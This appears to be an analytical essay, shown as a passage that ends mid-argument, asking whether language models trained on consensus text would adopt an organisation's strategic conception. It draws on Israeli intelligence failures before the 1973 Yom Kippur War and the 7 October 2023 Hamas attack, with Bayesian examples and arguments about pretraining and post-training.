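# Would a language model trained on consensus text share an organization's strategic conception?

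## The 1973 concept and what it would mean for a model to hold one

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and took its army by surprise. Israel's military intelligence branch, Aman, had watched both armies gather on the borders, but the day before the attack it still rated war a "low probability". Israelis call the assumption behind that estimate "the concept" (*konzeptziya* in Hebrew). It is an example of a strategic conception, an organization's shared assumption about what an adversary wants and can do, which its members use to interpret new reports.

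Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now entering intelligence analysis. In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years the agency would build AI co-workers into its analytic platforms to help draft key judgments (Graves, 2026, *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*). Most of what people write about an adversary is consensus text, meaning that it repeats or presupposes the expert view of the day, and an agency's own files may be even more uniform. Because these models learn from text, they could absorb the conception along with the facts. Whether they would is an empirical question, but it is unclear until we define what it means to hold a conception. The Israeli case is a well-documented place to start.

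### The concept and its origin

Since the 1967 war, Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula and Syria's Golan Heights. About four-fifths of its soldiers were reservists who needed time to mobilize, so defending both fronts depended on early warning. According to *Enigma*, a history of the failure from the Washington think tank Brookings, planners counted on at least two days' notice, and Aman had promised in writing in 1972 that five or six days were much more likely.

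The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry after the war, described the concept in two parts. Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, especially at the main airfields, and so paralyse the Israeli air force. Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt. Together, these made Egyptian air power the single test for war. If Egypt lacked the aircraft, neither country would go to war, regardless of what the Syrian army was doing on the Golan.

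The clause about Egypt was based mostly on intelligence from Cairo. From about 1970 the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had a paid source near the top of the Egyptian government: Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of President Gamal Abdel Nasser and later a close aide to Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat. Marwan received 50,000 pounds a meeting and usually brought documents. According to Brookings, he reported that Sadat would not attack until he had Arab partners and the Soviet Union had supplied longer-range fighter-bombers and Scud missiles. The fighter-bombers were to hit Israeli aircraft on their bases, and the Scuds were to deter Israel from bombing Cairo by threatening Tel Aviv. Marwan's report seems to have been an accurate account of Sadat's thinking at the time. The Israelis themselves added the inference that the Arabs would not attack for years, because they believed any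 Arab offensive was bound to fail.

Egyptian thinking moved on and the Israeli version of it did not. After April 1973 Marwan told the Mossad that Sadat now believed Soviet anti-aircraft missiles would give his army enough cover to cross the Suez Canal and advance about five miles into Sinai. That plan required no long-range bombers. In August the Soviet Union delivered a brigade of Scuds as well. So Sadat had dropped his condition about aircraft and was on the way to meeting the one about missiles, and Aman's estimate stayed where it was. (Eli Zeira, who headed Aman at the time, came to believe that Marwan was a double agent who had planted the concept. Most experts who have looked at the evidence disagree, as Brookings notes, though an Israeli newspaper investigation revived the charge in 2025.)

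Israeli leaders believed more than the two clauses about weapons and allies. *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War* (Shalom, 2024) examines a speech that Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, gave to senior security officials on 17 July 1973. Dayan said little about the military balance. He spoke at length about the thaw between the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which wanted a war in the region, and about American support for Israel. His view rested on a judgement that Egypt depended too heavily on Moscow to defy it. Shalom concludes that the basis of the concept was far broader than its military part. One speech, given a few months before an election, is weak evidence of what a whole leadership believed, but the minutes of other meetings that spring support the same conclusion. The breadth matters for a language model because beliefs of this kind appear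 in passing throughout a body of text, not only where somebody states a rule about bombers.

### From "low probability" to war

Aman had recently been right to doubt a warning of war. In April 1973 Marwan warned that war would begin in mid-May. Zeira told the government on 24 April that the likelihood of Egypt opening fire in May was "very small". The army called up some reserves anyway, and no attack came.

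On 1 October Egypt began what its newspapers described as a large exercise along the canal. Two days later Arye Shalev, Aman's head of research, briefed the prime minister, Golda Meir. He attributed the Egyptian build-up to the exercise and the Syrian one to fear of an Israeli attack, after an air battle in September in which Syria had lost 13 aircraft. He also reminded Meir that Aman had been right in May. *Israel* (1974), the text of the commission's partial report in the *Journal of Palestine Studies*, records that war did not seem likely to Shalev because there had been "no change in their assessment of the state of forces". Nobody present disagreed. This is close to a pure example of the concept in use, because Shalev held fixed a premise about what Egypt believed and interpreted the troops on the border accordingly.

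Aman's 43-paragraph appraisal of 5 October again gave war a "low probability". Late that evening Marwan met the head of the Mossad in London. The resulting telegram survives in translation in the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*. Marwan put the chance of an attack the next day at "99 percent", and two other details in the telegram bear directly on the concept. Egypt's new surface-to-surface missiles were not yet operational and would not be used, so Sadat was going to war without one of the weapons he had supposedly been waiting for. The war was also growing out of a military exercise, so "it is an exercise" and "it is an attack" had never been mutually exclusive explanations.

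At about 04.30 Zeira notified the army that war would start at 18.00, but it started at about 14.00. Five Syrian divisions with 1,400 tanks faced 177 Israeli tanks on the Golan, while five Egyptian infantry divisions crossed the canal against some 450 soldiers in 16 small forts. Israel recovered and finished the war with troops on the far side of the canal and near Damascus. Its casualties were 2,656 dead and 7,250 wounded.

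### What the Agranat Commission found

Shimon Agranat, chief justice of the Supreme Court, chaired the commission. According to the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*, the commission heard 58 witnesses in 140 sessions and published its partial report on 1 April 1974, after which Meir resigned and her government fell.

The commission gave three reasons for the failure of the officers who evaluated intelligence. First, they clung to the concept, which in practice had become obsolete. Second, Zeira had assured the army that he could always give enough warning for an orderly call-up of the reserves, and the commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. Third, Aman received many warning reports in the last days before the war and explained them away. The Syrian and Egyptian deployments were unprecedented in size and in their orientation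 towards the fronts, yet the officers were willing to interpret Syria's as defensive and Egypt's as another exercise like the earlier ones.

The commission also criticized the structure of the system. Aman was the only body in the country that evaluated intelligence, so the chief of staff, the ministers and the prime minister all worked from one assessment. The commission wrote that Zeira had encountered settled patterns of thought when he took office and had then strengthened them. Its finding on Shalev is more relevant here. Shalev testified that his approach to the concept was flexible and that he was prepared to reassess its validity from time to time. The commission compared this testimony with his department's documents and his remarks in meetings, and found that his evaluations never left the framework of the concept. It recommended removing both men and the chief of staff, David Elazar.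 It declined to rule on the ministers' parliamentary responsibility, although according to Brookings the political leadership had believed in the concept as deeply as the analysts had.

The commission wrote its two clauses with hindsight, and they are probably more precise than anything the officers had in mind at the time. But Shalev's briefing of 3 October is good evidence that the officers were using something like the rule.

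### How a conception changes the reading of evidence

A conception could do harm by setting the initial estimate of the probability of war too low, or by changing how much weight each new report gets. The initial estimate and the weight of the evidence are separate terms in Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

The rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If bridging equipment appears at the canal four times as often before a war as in peacetime, its ratio is 4. Revising the estimate is then a matter of multiplication:

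odds after = odds before × ratio of signal 1 × ratio of signal 2 × ratio of signal 3

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst starts at 5% and sees three independent signals, each with a ratio of 4. The odds become 64 to 19, or about 77%. A colleague also starts at 5% but thinks an exercise would produce each signal almost as readily as a war would, so each ratio is only 1.1. The colleague's odds become 1.33 to 19, or about 6.5%. They agree on the starting estimate and the facts, but only the analyst would mobilize the reserves. Varying the starting estimate as well shows that it has little effect when an exercise readily explains the signals.

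| Starting probability of war | Ratio of each signal | Probability after three signals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 77% |
| 5% | 1.1 | 6.5% |
| 1% | 4 | 39% |
| 20% | 1.1 | 25% |

An analyst who starts at 1% and takes the signals at face value ends up more worried than one who starts at 20% and can explain each signal away. If each signal has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, it takes 31 of them to raise 5% to even odds. Bar (2024), a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, makes the same point without the arithmetic in *7 October*. Bar writes that before the Hamas attack of 2023, the conception was used to judge whether signals were valid, when it should have been treated as a hypothesis and tested against them.

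None of this makes a low ratio irrational in itself. Egypt had held exercises on the canal before, and the alarm of that spring had come to nothing. An analyst who took account of this was using a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The base rate depends on which cases are included. None of the earlier Egyptian exercises had ended in an invasion, but there had been no earlier deployments as large as the one in October, and it was no longer obvious that the record of the smaller ones applied.

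The multiplication also assumes that, once one knows whether war is coming, each signal is independent of the others. Troop movements, cancelled leave and forward stocks of ammunition are not independent in this way, because a single order can produce all three. In the extreme case, where the three always appear together, they provide only as much evidence as one signal, and the probability of war rises from 5% to about 17% instead of 77%.

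An exercise is a common cause of this sort. Suppose each signal appears with probability 0.8 before a war, 0.73 during an exercise and 0.2 on a quiet border, and that exercises are under way in a tenth of peaceful periods. All three signals together are then about 11 times as probable before a war as in peace, rather than the 64 times given by simple multiplication, and the analyst should put the probability of war at roughly 37%. Taking the possibility of an exercise seriously should therefore bring the estimate well below 77%, but an analyst would reach 6.5% only by being sure beforehand that any peacetime build-up would be an exercise. Egypt's announcement was some reason to believe that, but it was also a reason to look for evidence that an exercise would not produce. Such evidence appeared on 5 October, when the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria,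 but Aman did not change its estimate.

A likelihood ratio also needs a rival hypothesis worth the name. A minority hypothesis is an explanation of the evidence that few experts hold but that the evidence does not rule out. In 1973 the one that mattered was that Sadat would fight a limited war in order to bring Israel to the negotiating table, which is how Small Wars Journal's *The Negative and the Print* (2026) describes the Egyptian strategy. An analyst who considers only a full reconquest of Sinai will go on asking about bombers, and quite reasonably, since a reconquest did need them. (The same article argues, on what its author calls provisional evidence, that a later Israeli conception exaggerated the threat from Iran in 2026. Conceptions can push the ratios up as well as down.)

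### How developers make a language model

A language model begins as a network of many billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run a huge collection of text through it. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the piece that followed slightly more probable. Developers don't enter facts or opinions separately. The same numbers come to encode whatever regularities help predict the text, including the assumptions of experts.

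Post-training turns the result into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and then reward the answers that raters prefer or that pass an automatic check. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as ten years of an agency's reports. An agency can also put the reports into the prompt, the text the model receives with each request, without changing the model's numbers.

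A conception could enter a model by any of these routes. The pretraining text may contain the published expert view, raters may prefer answers that resemble it, and an agency's files reflect the judgement of whoever decided what to keep. After the 1973 war, Yoel Ben Porat, a former head of Aman's signals unit, tried to trace the raw intelligence that could have contradicted the concept. Bar reports that he found officers had never filed most of it because they had judged it unreliable. The story rests on a private conversation in 1980, so it is weak evidence. If it is true, though, a model fine-tuned on Aman's files would have learned from a record that already lacked much of the contrary evidence.

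A contrarian output is a model's answer that departs from the view its reader's organization holds. The answer need not be correct, and whether it is contrarian depends on the reader. A forecast of war would have been contrarian at Aman on 5 October, but not to Sadat, who had already decided to attack.

### Three things a model might do

People speak loosely when they say a model "believes" something. For a strategic conception, it helps to separate three kinds of behaviour, because a model could show one without the others.

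A model might repeat the conception when asked, for example by listing bombers and missiles as Egypt's conditions for going to war. This alone is harmless. A history student can recite the conception too, and an analyst in 1973 could have done so every morning without harm if he had then read the day's reports on their merits.

A model might use the concept to interpret new reports even when the request does not mention it. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of forty reports, and the model puts the bridging equipment under the heading of the exercise, puts it in the last paragraph, or leaves it out. In Bayes' rule, this amounts to treating evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 as though the ratio were 1.1. Graves has this danger in mind when comparing the concept with the work that agencies plan to give to AI: a system that selects, ranks and summarizes reports may have narrowed what a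 human analyst considers before the analyst begins to reason.

Or a model might keep the conception even against strong evidence that the conception cannot easily explain. The evacuation of the Soviet families was evidence of this kind, and Marwan's telegram was stronger still. One would measure how far the model's estimate moves when it is given such a report. Even Aman did not resist such evidence indefinitely. Zeira concluded on the morning of 6 October that war would come that day, but by then it was too late to mobilize the reserves in an orderly way.

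A model would reproduce the failure of 1973 by using a conception to interpret reports and keeping it despite strong evidence, not merely by reciting it. What a model says about a conception is a poor guide to whether it does either, and can make it seem more open-minded than it is. Shalev described himself to the commission as open-minded about the concept, but his department's documents showed that he was not. A model might likewise write a balanced paragraph on a conception's limits when asked, and still interpret every new report to fit it. An examiner who only asked the model about its views would miss this, so it is better to check, as the commission did, how evidence was handled in the assessments.

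An agency considering such a model therefore needs to answer three questions. Does training on published expert opinion, or on the agency's own reports, encode the conception deeply enough to affect how the model handles new evidence? If so, can users still get it to produce base rates and minority hypotheses, which the training text may well contain alongside the prevailing view? And would anybody in the organization believe them? Better models alone cannot settle the last question, since some Aman officers expected war in 1973 and their superiors did not listen.

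## What the written record said before the attacks of 1973 and 2023

A model can learn a conception from text only if people wrote it down, and the same is largely true of the hypotheses that contradict it. Extensive records of the 1973 war and the Hamas attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023 let us work out roughly what a reader could have found in print the day before each attack, and what the agencies had in their own files. The public and secret versions of the prevailing view differed a good deal in 1973 but were almost the same in 2023.

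### Sadat's threats and how people read them

Sadat often threatened war in public. In late 1971 he toured the Suez Canal in a khaki uniform, told his troops that "the time to fight has come", and promised to meet them next in Sinai. According to Time's *Middle East*, this set off the worst war scare since the canal ceasefire 16 months earlier, and people in Cairo smeared blue paint over their headlights. Sadat had called 1971 the year of decision, but it ended without one. In 1972, after expelling Soviet military personnel, he hinted to Newsweek that American oil interests might suffer. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Sadat Newsweek Interview Seen in Israel* reported that observers in Israel took this as an attempt to threaten or coax Washington into a new policy.

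In March 1973 Sadat formed a new government to prepare for war, according to the history of Egypt in the American handbook series Country Studies. That spring he again spoke to Newsweek, telling its senior editor, Arnaud de Borchgrave, that he was preparing Egypt for war and admitting that his envoy Hafez Ismail had come back from Washington with nothing. JTA's *Sadat's Threats Aimed at U.S. Officials, Egyptian Public, Israelis Say* reported that Israeli sources called the threats empty because they believed Sadat knew that any military adventure would end in defeat. They thought he wanted to persuade American officials that the Middle East was more dangerous than those officials had assumed. They had also seen nothing unusual on the Egyptian side of the canal. The dispatch ends with a recent statement by the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, that Israel would react with the utmost severity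 even to "limited" Egyptian action.

A model trained on that dispatch would be trained on both Sadat's threat and, within a few lines of it, an authoritative reason for ignoring it. Elazar's remark in the dispatch also hints at a limited war, the minority hypothesis that mattered. The public reason for ignoring the threat only loosely resembled the concept. It was based on Arab weakness in general and did not mention bombers, Scud missiles or Syria.

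This view of Arab weakness was the common opinion at the time. The CIA historian Matthew Penney describes it in *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), a booklet the CIA released with declassified documents. Western analysts believed the 1967 war had proved Israel so superior that the Arabs would avoid another war at all costs. They also thought Arab armies were unsuited to modern warfare and incapable of the deception needed to achieve surprise. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, did not take Sadat's threats seriously either, according to Makovsky (2023), in *Miscalculations and Legacies*. Time reported that October that even Egyptians had scoffed when Sadat repeated his warning a few weeks before the war.

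They had some reason to scoff at Sadat's threats, because he made them so often that another one was little evidence of when he would attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he threatened war in eight out of ten months when an attack was coming and in seven out of ten when it was not. A threat in a given month would then have a likelihood ratio of 8 to 7, which would raise a 5% estimate of the chance of an attack to only 5.7%.

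Sadat's words could still reveal a good deal about what he wanted. The Israeli sources had concluded that he was addressing Washington. They could easily have inferred that he might also start a war, even a losing one, to send Washington a message. American analysts drew that inference in secret a few weeks later.

### What American analysts wrote in secret

Much of the Israeli record is still closed, so the declassified American files are the best available example of an agency's own record before the 1973 war. May 1973 is especially well documented because the Arab preparations that spring had alarmed people in Washington as well as in Israel.

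The CIA's *Assessment of Indications of Hostilities Between the Arab States and Israel* (1973), dated 5 May, said that the Arab military moves meant little individually but together suggested a pattern that could be preparation for war. It said the moves were also part of an effort to alarm the world and put pressure on Israel and the United States, and concluded that the pattern so far gave the Arabs no rational basis for attacking. Nine days later the agency circulated a report from Egypt, the CIA's *Intelligence Information Cable* (1973). It said that well-informed Egyptians, who had long believed Sadat was bluffing, now called that belief naive. They pointed to more serious training in the armed forces and to a reorganization of civil defence, supplies and the economy. They also thought that a friendly public word from Nixon would probably make Sadat relax his preparations.

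On 17 May, the American agencies gave their joint judgement in the CIA's *Possible Egyptian-Israeli Hostilities* (1973). The analysts wrote that Sadat's actions were consistent both with preparing to fight and with trying to stimulate diplomacy, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of about 1. They thought substantial fighting was unlikely in the next few weeks. They also thought the danger would probably rise if the summer's diplomacy produced nothing useful for Egypt, though war would not necessarily become probable even then.

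They also set out why Sadat might fight. Egyptian leaders were convinced that fighting would draw both superpowers into the search for a settlement, and they expected it to turn the Arab oil producers against the United States. If Egypt attacked, the analysts wrote, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences, rather than in hope of military gains". This is very close to the minority hypothesis, and it was written nearly five months before the war. The CIA's web page for the collection, *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, therefore goes too far in saying that the agency's analysts did not explore the possibility of a war for political ends. Penney more accurately writes that they considered the idea and then judged that there would be no attack.

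The estimate's larger mistake was about what Egypt could do. It said that Egypt could not seize and hold any part of Sinai against Israeli opposition, and that a Syrian second front would matter little militarily. It predicted brief commando raids or an artillery barrage, followed by massive Israeli retaliation. It also said that Sadat could probably not survive another sizable defeat, so on its premises a war would have been ruinous for him. A model trained on the estimate would therefore have taken in both the political motive for war and a military judgement that made that motive look much less persuasive.

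On 31 May the State Department's small intelligence bureau, INR, reached a different conclusion. Its desk officer for Egypt, Roger Merrick, put the odds of war by autumn at "better than even". He argued that Sadat would fight to bring in the great powers and so recover Sinai, and he expected oil embargoes to follow. According to the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified records, Merrick saw that Sadat had run out of political alternatives and that his forces were already in place without having alarmed anyone. The disagreement with the joint estimate was partly about timing, since a war can be unlikely within weeks and likely by autumn, but the other agencies also rejected Merrick's odds. The motive was much the same in both papers, and so, presumably, was much of the reporting behind them, but Merrick gave the motive more weight.

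By late September the evidence was far more specific. Penney quotes a report of 29 September on a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions along an 80-kilometre front. Brigade commanders already had their orders. An earlier report had described a joint Egyptian and Syrian operation in which troops would move into position under the guise of training. Yet the agencies still thought on 4 October that major hostilities were unlikely, and on the day before the war an American assessment noted large exercises in Egypt that did not look like preparations for an offensive, according to The Jerusalem Post's *CIA declassified intel files reveal briefings on Israel* (2016). In a paper published on the day of the attack, analysts called a Syrian military adventure "suicidal". An official post-mortem that December found that the intelligence had been "plentiful, ominous, and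 often accurate".

### Who could read the files

An agency's files in 1973 were split up, so what a model learned from them would depend on which ones it was given. The September reports on the Syrian plan went to a very restricted group of readers. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned of war in the region when he visited the United States in June, but Kissinger told nobody at the State Department about the warning. Merrick's memorandum later went missing. Even State Department historians with security clearances could not find it, and it surfaced only in 2013. A model with an ordinary analyst's access would have seen many assessments that repeated the prevailing view and perhaps none of these three items.

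The American files were not an independent check on the Israeli ones either. American analysts found it hard to contradict Israel about its own security, and Kissinger's officials felt no alarm because the Israelis kept telling them there was no danger. Ray Cline, the head of INR, who had signed Merrick's memorandum, said afterwards that the Americans had been partly "brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves". The remark appears in a National Security Archive collection of documents on the war. This matters for a model because a thousand American and Israeli documents expressing the same opinion look like wide agreement, when many may go back to a few officers in Tel Aviv.

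The Israeli files, unlike the press stories and the American estimates, contained a weapons condition for Egypt going to war, which came from Marwan's reports. The American estimate of 17 May discusses Egypt's aircraft, including bombers with air-to-surface missiles and Mirage fighter-bombers from Libya. The analysts wrote that these marginal improvements could provide the occasion for new fighting, but they did not make any aircraft a condition of war.

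A model trained only on public text would probably have learned the general belief that Egypt would lose a war and knew it. It could not have learned Aman's version, the concept, unless it leaked. The general belief may have been just as dangerous. Aman's concept included conditions that a reader could check, and Marwan's later reports had already contradicted one of them. The general belief included no such conditions, so it is hard to say what would have refuted it other than an Egyptian success on the battlefield.

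### The conception of Hamas in 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist group that had ruled Gaza since 2007, led an attack that killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. The Israeli military completed its first official inquiry in February 2025 and released only part of it. According to an English summary quoted in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack*, the army mistakenly believed that Hamas neither wanted a major war nor was preparing for one. Intelligence officers thought Hamas cared more about governing Gaza than about fighting Israel. The inquiry also found that Hamas had used deception to strengthen this impression.

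The first assumption seems to have been backed up by a second, that intelligence would give timely warning if Hamas did decide to attack. Zeira had promised the army similar warning before 1973. In both cases, the expectation of warning made it seem less risky to rely on the main assumption than it was.

Evidence supported the belief that Israel had deterred Hamas. Hamas had stayed out of several rounds of fighting between Israel and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, most recently in May 2023. Successive Israeli governments acted on the belief by letting money from Qatar flow into Gaza.

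Officials and experts also expressed the conception in public, in nearly the form that the inquiry later found inside the army. Shortly before the attack, Israel's national security adviser, Tzachi Hanegbi, described Hamas as understanding "the implications of further defiance". In an interview published in July 2022, Nitzan Nuriel, a former head of counter-terrorism in the prime minister's office, said that the fighting of 2021 might have created a new level of deterrence and that Hamas was doing almost everything it could to prevent fire from Gaza. When asked, in effect, how long this would last, he said he did not know. A model trained on such text could have learned almost all of the 2023 conception, along with some of its holders' doubts.

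Public text also contained evidence against the prevailing view. Several former officials had warned against underestimating Hamas. In the spring and summer of 2023, former security chiefs and a leading Israeli think tank warned that the country's political crisis could weaken deterrence and tempt its enemies to attack. On 31 August the National Security Council published a travel advisory mentioning that Hamas and Islamic Jihad were increasingly motivated to kidnap people in Israel.

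Each year Hamas joined other armed groups in Gaza for an exercise called "Strong Pillar", in which fighters practised storming Israeli military structures and taking captives. Hamas broadcast such drills. Like Sadat's speeches, the broadcasts had come every year without an invasion following, so they were weak evidence that an attack was imminent, but they were much better evidence of what kind of attack Hamas had in mind.

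### The Jericho Wall plan

Israel had also obtained a Hamas plan to invade southern Israel, which it called "Jericho Wall". The plan described an operation that largely matched the 2023 attack and the training that fighters would need. Accounts differ on when Israel obtained it, but all of them place it well before the attack. Some give 2018 and others 2022, while early press reports said only that the army had held it for more than a year. The dates may refer to different versions. A secret memorandum signed in 2016 by the defence minister, Avigdor Liberman, already mentioned an earlier Hamas attack plan and noted that the group had bought drones and equipment for jamming satellite navigation.

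Officers who studied the plan judged it unrealistic. Press reports quote one description of it as "aspirational". According to Israeli television, the head of Aman and the general in charge of the southern front had seen it, but it did not reach the army's top leadership or the prime minister.

The military had expected a raid by about 70 attackers, but by its own count about 5,600 came, 80 times as many. Some were Gazans who followed the assault force through the broken fence, whom no plan would have listed. These followers numbered about 1,000, according to one British assessment. Even if the military's count includes all of them, the remainder is more than 60 times the expected number. An error that large was about what Hamas could do as well as what it wanted, like the American mistake about Egypt.

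It was perhaps not foolish to discount the plan by itself. Armies and armed groups write many plans that they never use, so the existence of one is modest evidence that an attack is coming. Training that follows the plan step by step is stronger evidence, and in July 2023 an analyst in Aman's signals unit pointed out that a recent Hamas exercise had done this. Nobody could have made this comparison from the broadcasts alone, because it required knowledge of the plan.

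After the analyst's warning, the army's Gaza Division wrote a paper that went further, predicting a mass invasion by Hamas and the capture of as many as 250 people. The paper gave no date, but its figure was almost exactly the number of people captured in the 2023 attack.

Israeli commanders still relied on the conception the night before the attack. Late on 6 October 2023, the domestic security service learned that a large number of Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza. The same thing had happened during earlier exercises, so it had an innocent explanation. Senior commanders consulted through the night without raising the ground forces' alert level. Aharon Haliva, the head of Aman, was on holiday and took no part, but he reportedly told colleagues afterwards that he would have taken the signs for a drill and left the matter until morning.

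### What each kind of training text would teach

Before each attack, public text contained both the conventional wisdom and the adversary's stated threats, while agency files contained both the specific conception and documents that contradicted it. A model trained on either could therefore have given a better answer than the prevailing view.

Public text revealed more about motives than about timing. Sadat had said what he wanted from the great powers, and Hamas had shown its fighters practising kidnappings, but neither had given a date. If asked for the most dangerous possibility, a model working from this material might reasonably have described the attack that came, while giving it a low probability for any particular week.

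The files were more specific than public text but more exposed to deception, because an adversary who knows that an agency is listening can tailor what it says. Hamas members are thought to have talked about avoiding another confrontation on channels that they assumed Israel was monitoring. Fine-tuning a model on those intercepts would have taught it the conception that Hamas wanted Israel to believe. Hamas's public drills, which analysts could dismiss as propaganda, were the more accurate signal of its plans. Public signals are not always more reliable, since governments and armed groups also bluff in public, as Sadat had done for two years.

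Files also record earlier readers' judgements. A model's training data would have included the Jericho Wall plan alongside the opinion that it was unrealistic. It would also have included some past warnings marked as false alarms, and that label can be wrong. Reports suggest that Hamas first planned its attack for the eve of Passover in 2023 and called it off after noticing changes in the Israeli deployment. The army then treated the warning as mistaken. If the reports are right, the warning was correct and had worked, but anyone using the files to estimate how often such warnings prove true would have counted it as a false alarm.

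The Egyptian record has a similar problem. American diplomats in Cairo once passed on a report that Egypt would attack across the canal between 15 April and 15 May, but no attack came. Their *Telegram From the Interests Section in Egypt to the Department of State* reports that when their source asked what had happened, a friend of Sadat replied that the president had meant to attack and the Soviets had talked him out of it. The friend may have been covering for a bluff, but a table of outcomes would not distinguish a bluff from an attack that somebody prevented.

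### The cases nobody investigates

Histories like these can show what people wrote and how others read it, but not how a model would have weighed the same documents. Merrick and the other American analysts drew opposite conclusions from similar material, so knowing that a hypothesis appears in the text is not enough to tell how probable a person or a model will consider it.

The written record is also selective, because governments set up commissions and declassify files after disasters. When an analyst dismisses an attack plan and nothing happens, nobody convenes an inquiry and the plan stays unpublished. If an agency holds fifty attack plans and its enemies carry out one, an officer who calls every plan unrealistic will be right 49 times, but historians will study the one he got wrong. A model that took every plan seriously would have caught Jericho Wall, but in this example it would also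 have raised 49 false alarms, each of which might have meant calling up reservists.

The same caution applies to the people who were right. INR's 1973 memorandum is famous because war came. Thirty years later the bureau correctly doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but it apparently shared the mistaken consensus that Iraq was seriously pursuing chemical and biological weapons. One would need all the bureau's forecasts, including the wars it expected that never happened, to judge whether Merrick's method was better than that of the other analysts. Judging the officers who dismissed Jericho Wall would likewise require the other plans in the same files and a record of what became of them.

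## Theoretical arguments about training on consensus text

In May 1973 American analysts wrote down the hypothesis of a war for political ends and still gave it little weight. Several writers expect a language model to do much the same, because of how developers train it. The argument has four premises:

1. Experts mostly write the prevailing view.
2. Next-word training teaches a model to reproduce what people wrote, in the proportions in which they wrote it.
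3. Post-training shifts those proportions further towards the commonest answer.
4. The resulting preference affects how the model interprets new evidence.

Different authors defend different parts of this argument, and every premise faces an objection. Most of the research is about the answers models give, and much less is about how they handle a new report, even though that is where the conception caused harm.

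### What experts write

*Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026), a paper on whether language models can do strategy, gives a business example. Before Apple released the iPhone in 2007, the industry agreed that a smartphone needed a keyboard or a stylus, a removable battery and a plastic screen. McBride writes that no expert had publicly proposed dropping all of these at once, so a model trained on the text of 2006 would have designed something like a BlackBerry. This thought experiment illustrates the case where a minority hypothesis is missing from the text altogether.

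Merrick had already argued for the hypothesis that mattered in 1973, the joint estimate had described it, and Sadat had come close to announcing it. People who disagree with the consensus also have more reason to write than people who accept it, so dissent may make up a larger share of the text than of expert opinion.

Two things, however, increase the consensus view's share of the text. Officials repeat an assessment in summaries, briefings and memoranda, so one opinion can become hundreds of documents. Writers also presuppose far more than they state. Someone who writes about next year's Israeli budget without mentioning war is assuming peace, but a count of explicit predictions would not include the article. The premise is probably right that most of the text reflects the consensus, but it is wrong if it means that the alternatives are absent.

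### What next-word training reproduces

Suppose that 90% of the texts on a crisis say "no war" and 10% say "war", and that they are otherwise alike. During pretraining, a model incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the words that came next. If it gives "no war" a probability of q, its average penalty is

−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

The average penalty is smallest, at about 0.33, when q is 0.9. A more confident model, with q at 0.99, would do slightly better on nine texts out of ten but so much worse on the tenth that its average penalty would rise to 0.47. A perfectly trained model therefore reproduces the 90/10 split, and anyone who samples ten answers has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing the minority answer, "war", at least once.

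An analyst who runs a model trained on consensus text a hundred times and reports the share of "war" answers as a probability has taken a rough poll of the training text, and the share of writers who predict war is not the probability of war. Suppose every expert privately puts the chance at 30% and then writes an article saying what he expects to happen. Every article will predict no war, and so will the model, every time, although none of the experts thinks the risk is small. Or suppose 10% of commentators predict war, but they might be people who predict it every year. To turn that 10% into a forecast, the analyst would need to know how often war had followed when a tenth of commentators predicted it. If it followed in 3 of 100 comparable crises, the base rate is 3%.

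Training might also favour true statements over false ones, which would make reproduction less neutral than the arithmetic suggests. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models trained from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied its training data would give the correct answer as much probability as all the wrong answers combined.

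A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59% of the time when the errors were random, but 49% of the time, which is no preference, when all the errors followed one false rule. Models with up to three billion parameters showed the same contrast. When four-fifths of the solutions followed the false rule, the model ranked the false answer above the correct one in 90% of pairs.

A strategic conception is more like the single false rule than the random errors. "Egypt lacks the bombers, so this is an exercise" interprets every build-up in the same predictable way, whereas analysts' individual errors vary. If Krestnikov's result applies here, training would tend to remove those errors and preserve the conception. It may not apply, because one false rule of a different design lost ground to the truth, for reasons the experiments did not settle, and Krestnikov makes no claim about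 much larger commercial models.

### How post-training sharpens the split

If post-training squares the two probabilities (giving 0.81 and 0.01) and rescales them to add up to one, the minority share falls from 10% to 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%. The chance of seeing "war" at least once in ten answers then falls from 65% to about 11.5%. Raising the probabilities to a higher power would shrink the minority share further.

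| Power applied to the probabilities | Minority share | Chance of seeing it in ten answers | Answers needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 10% | 65% | 7 |
| 1.5 | 3.6% | 30% | 20 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 11.5% | 57 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 1.4% | 506 |

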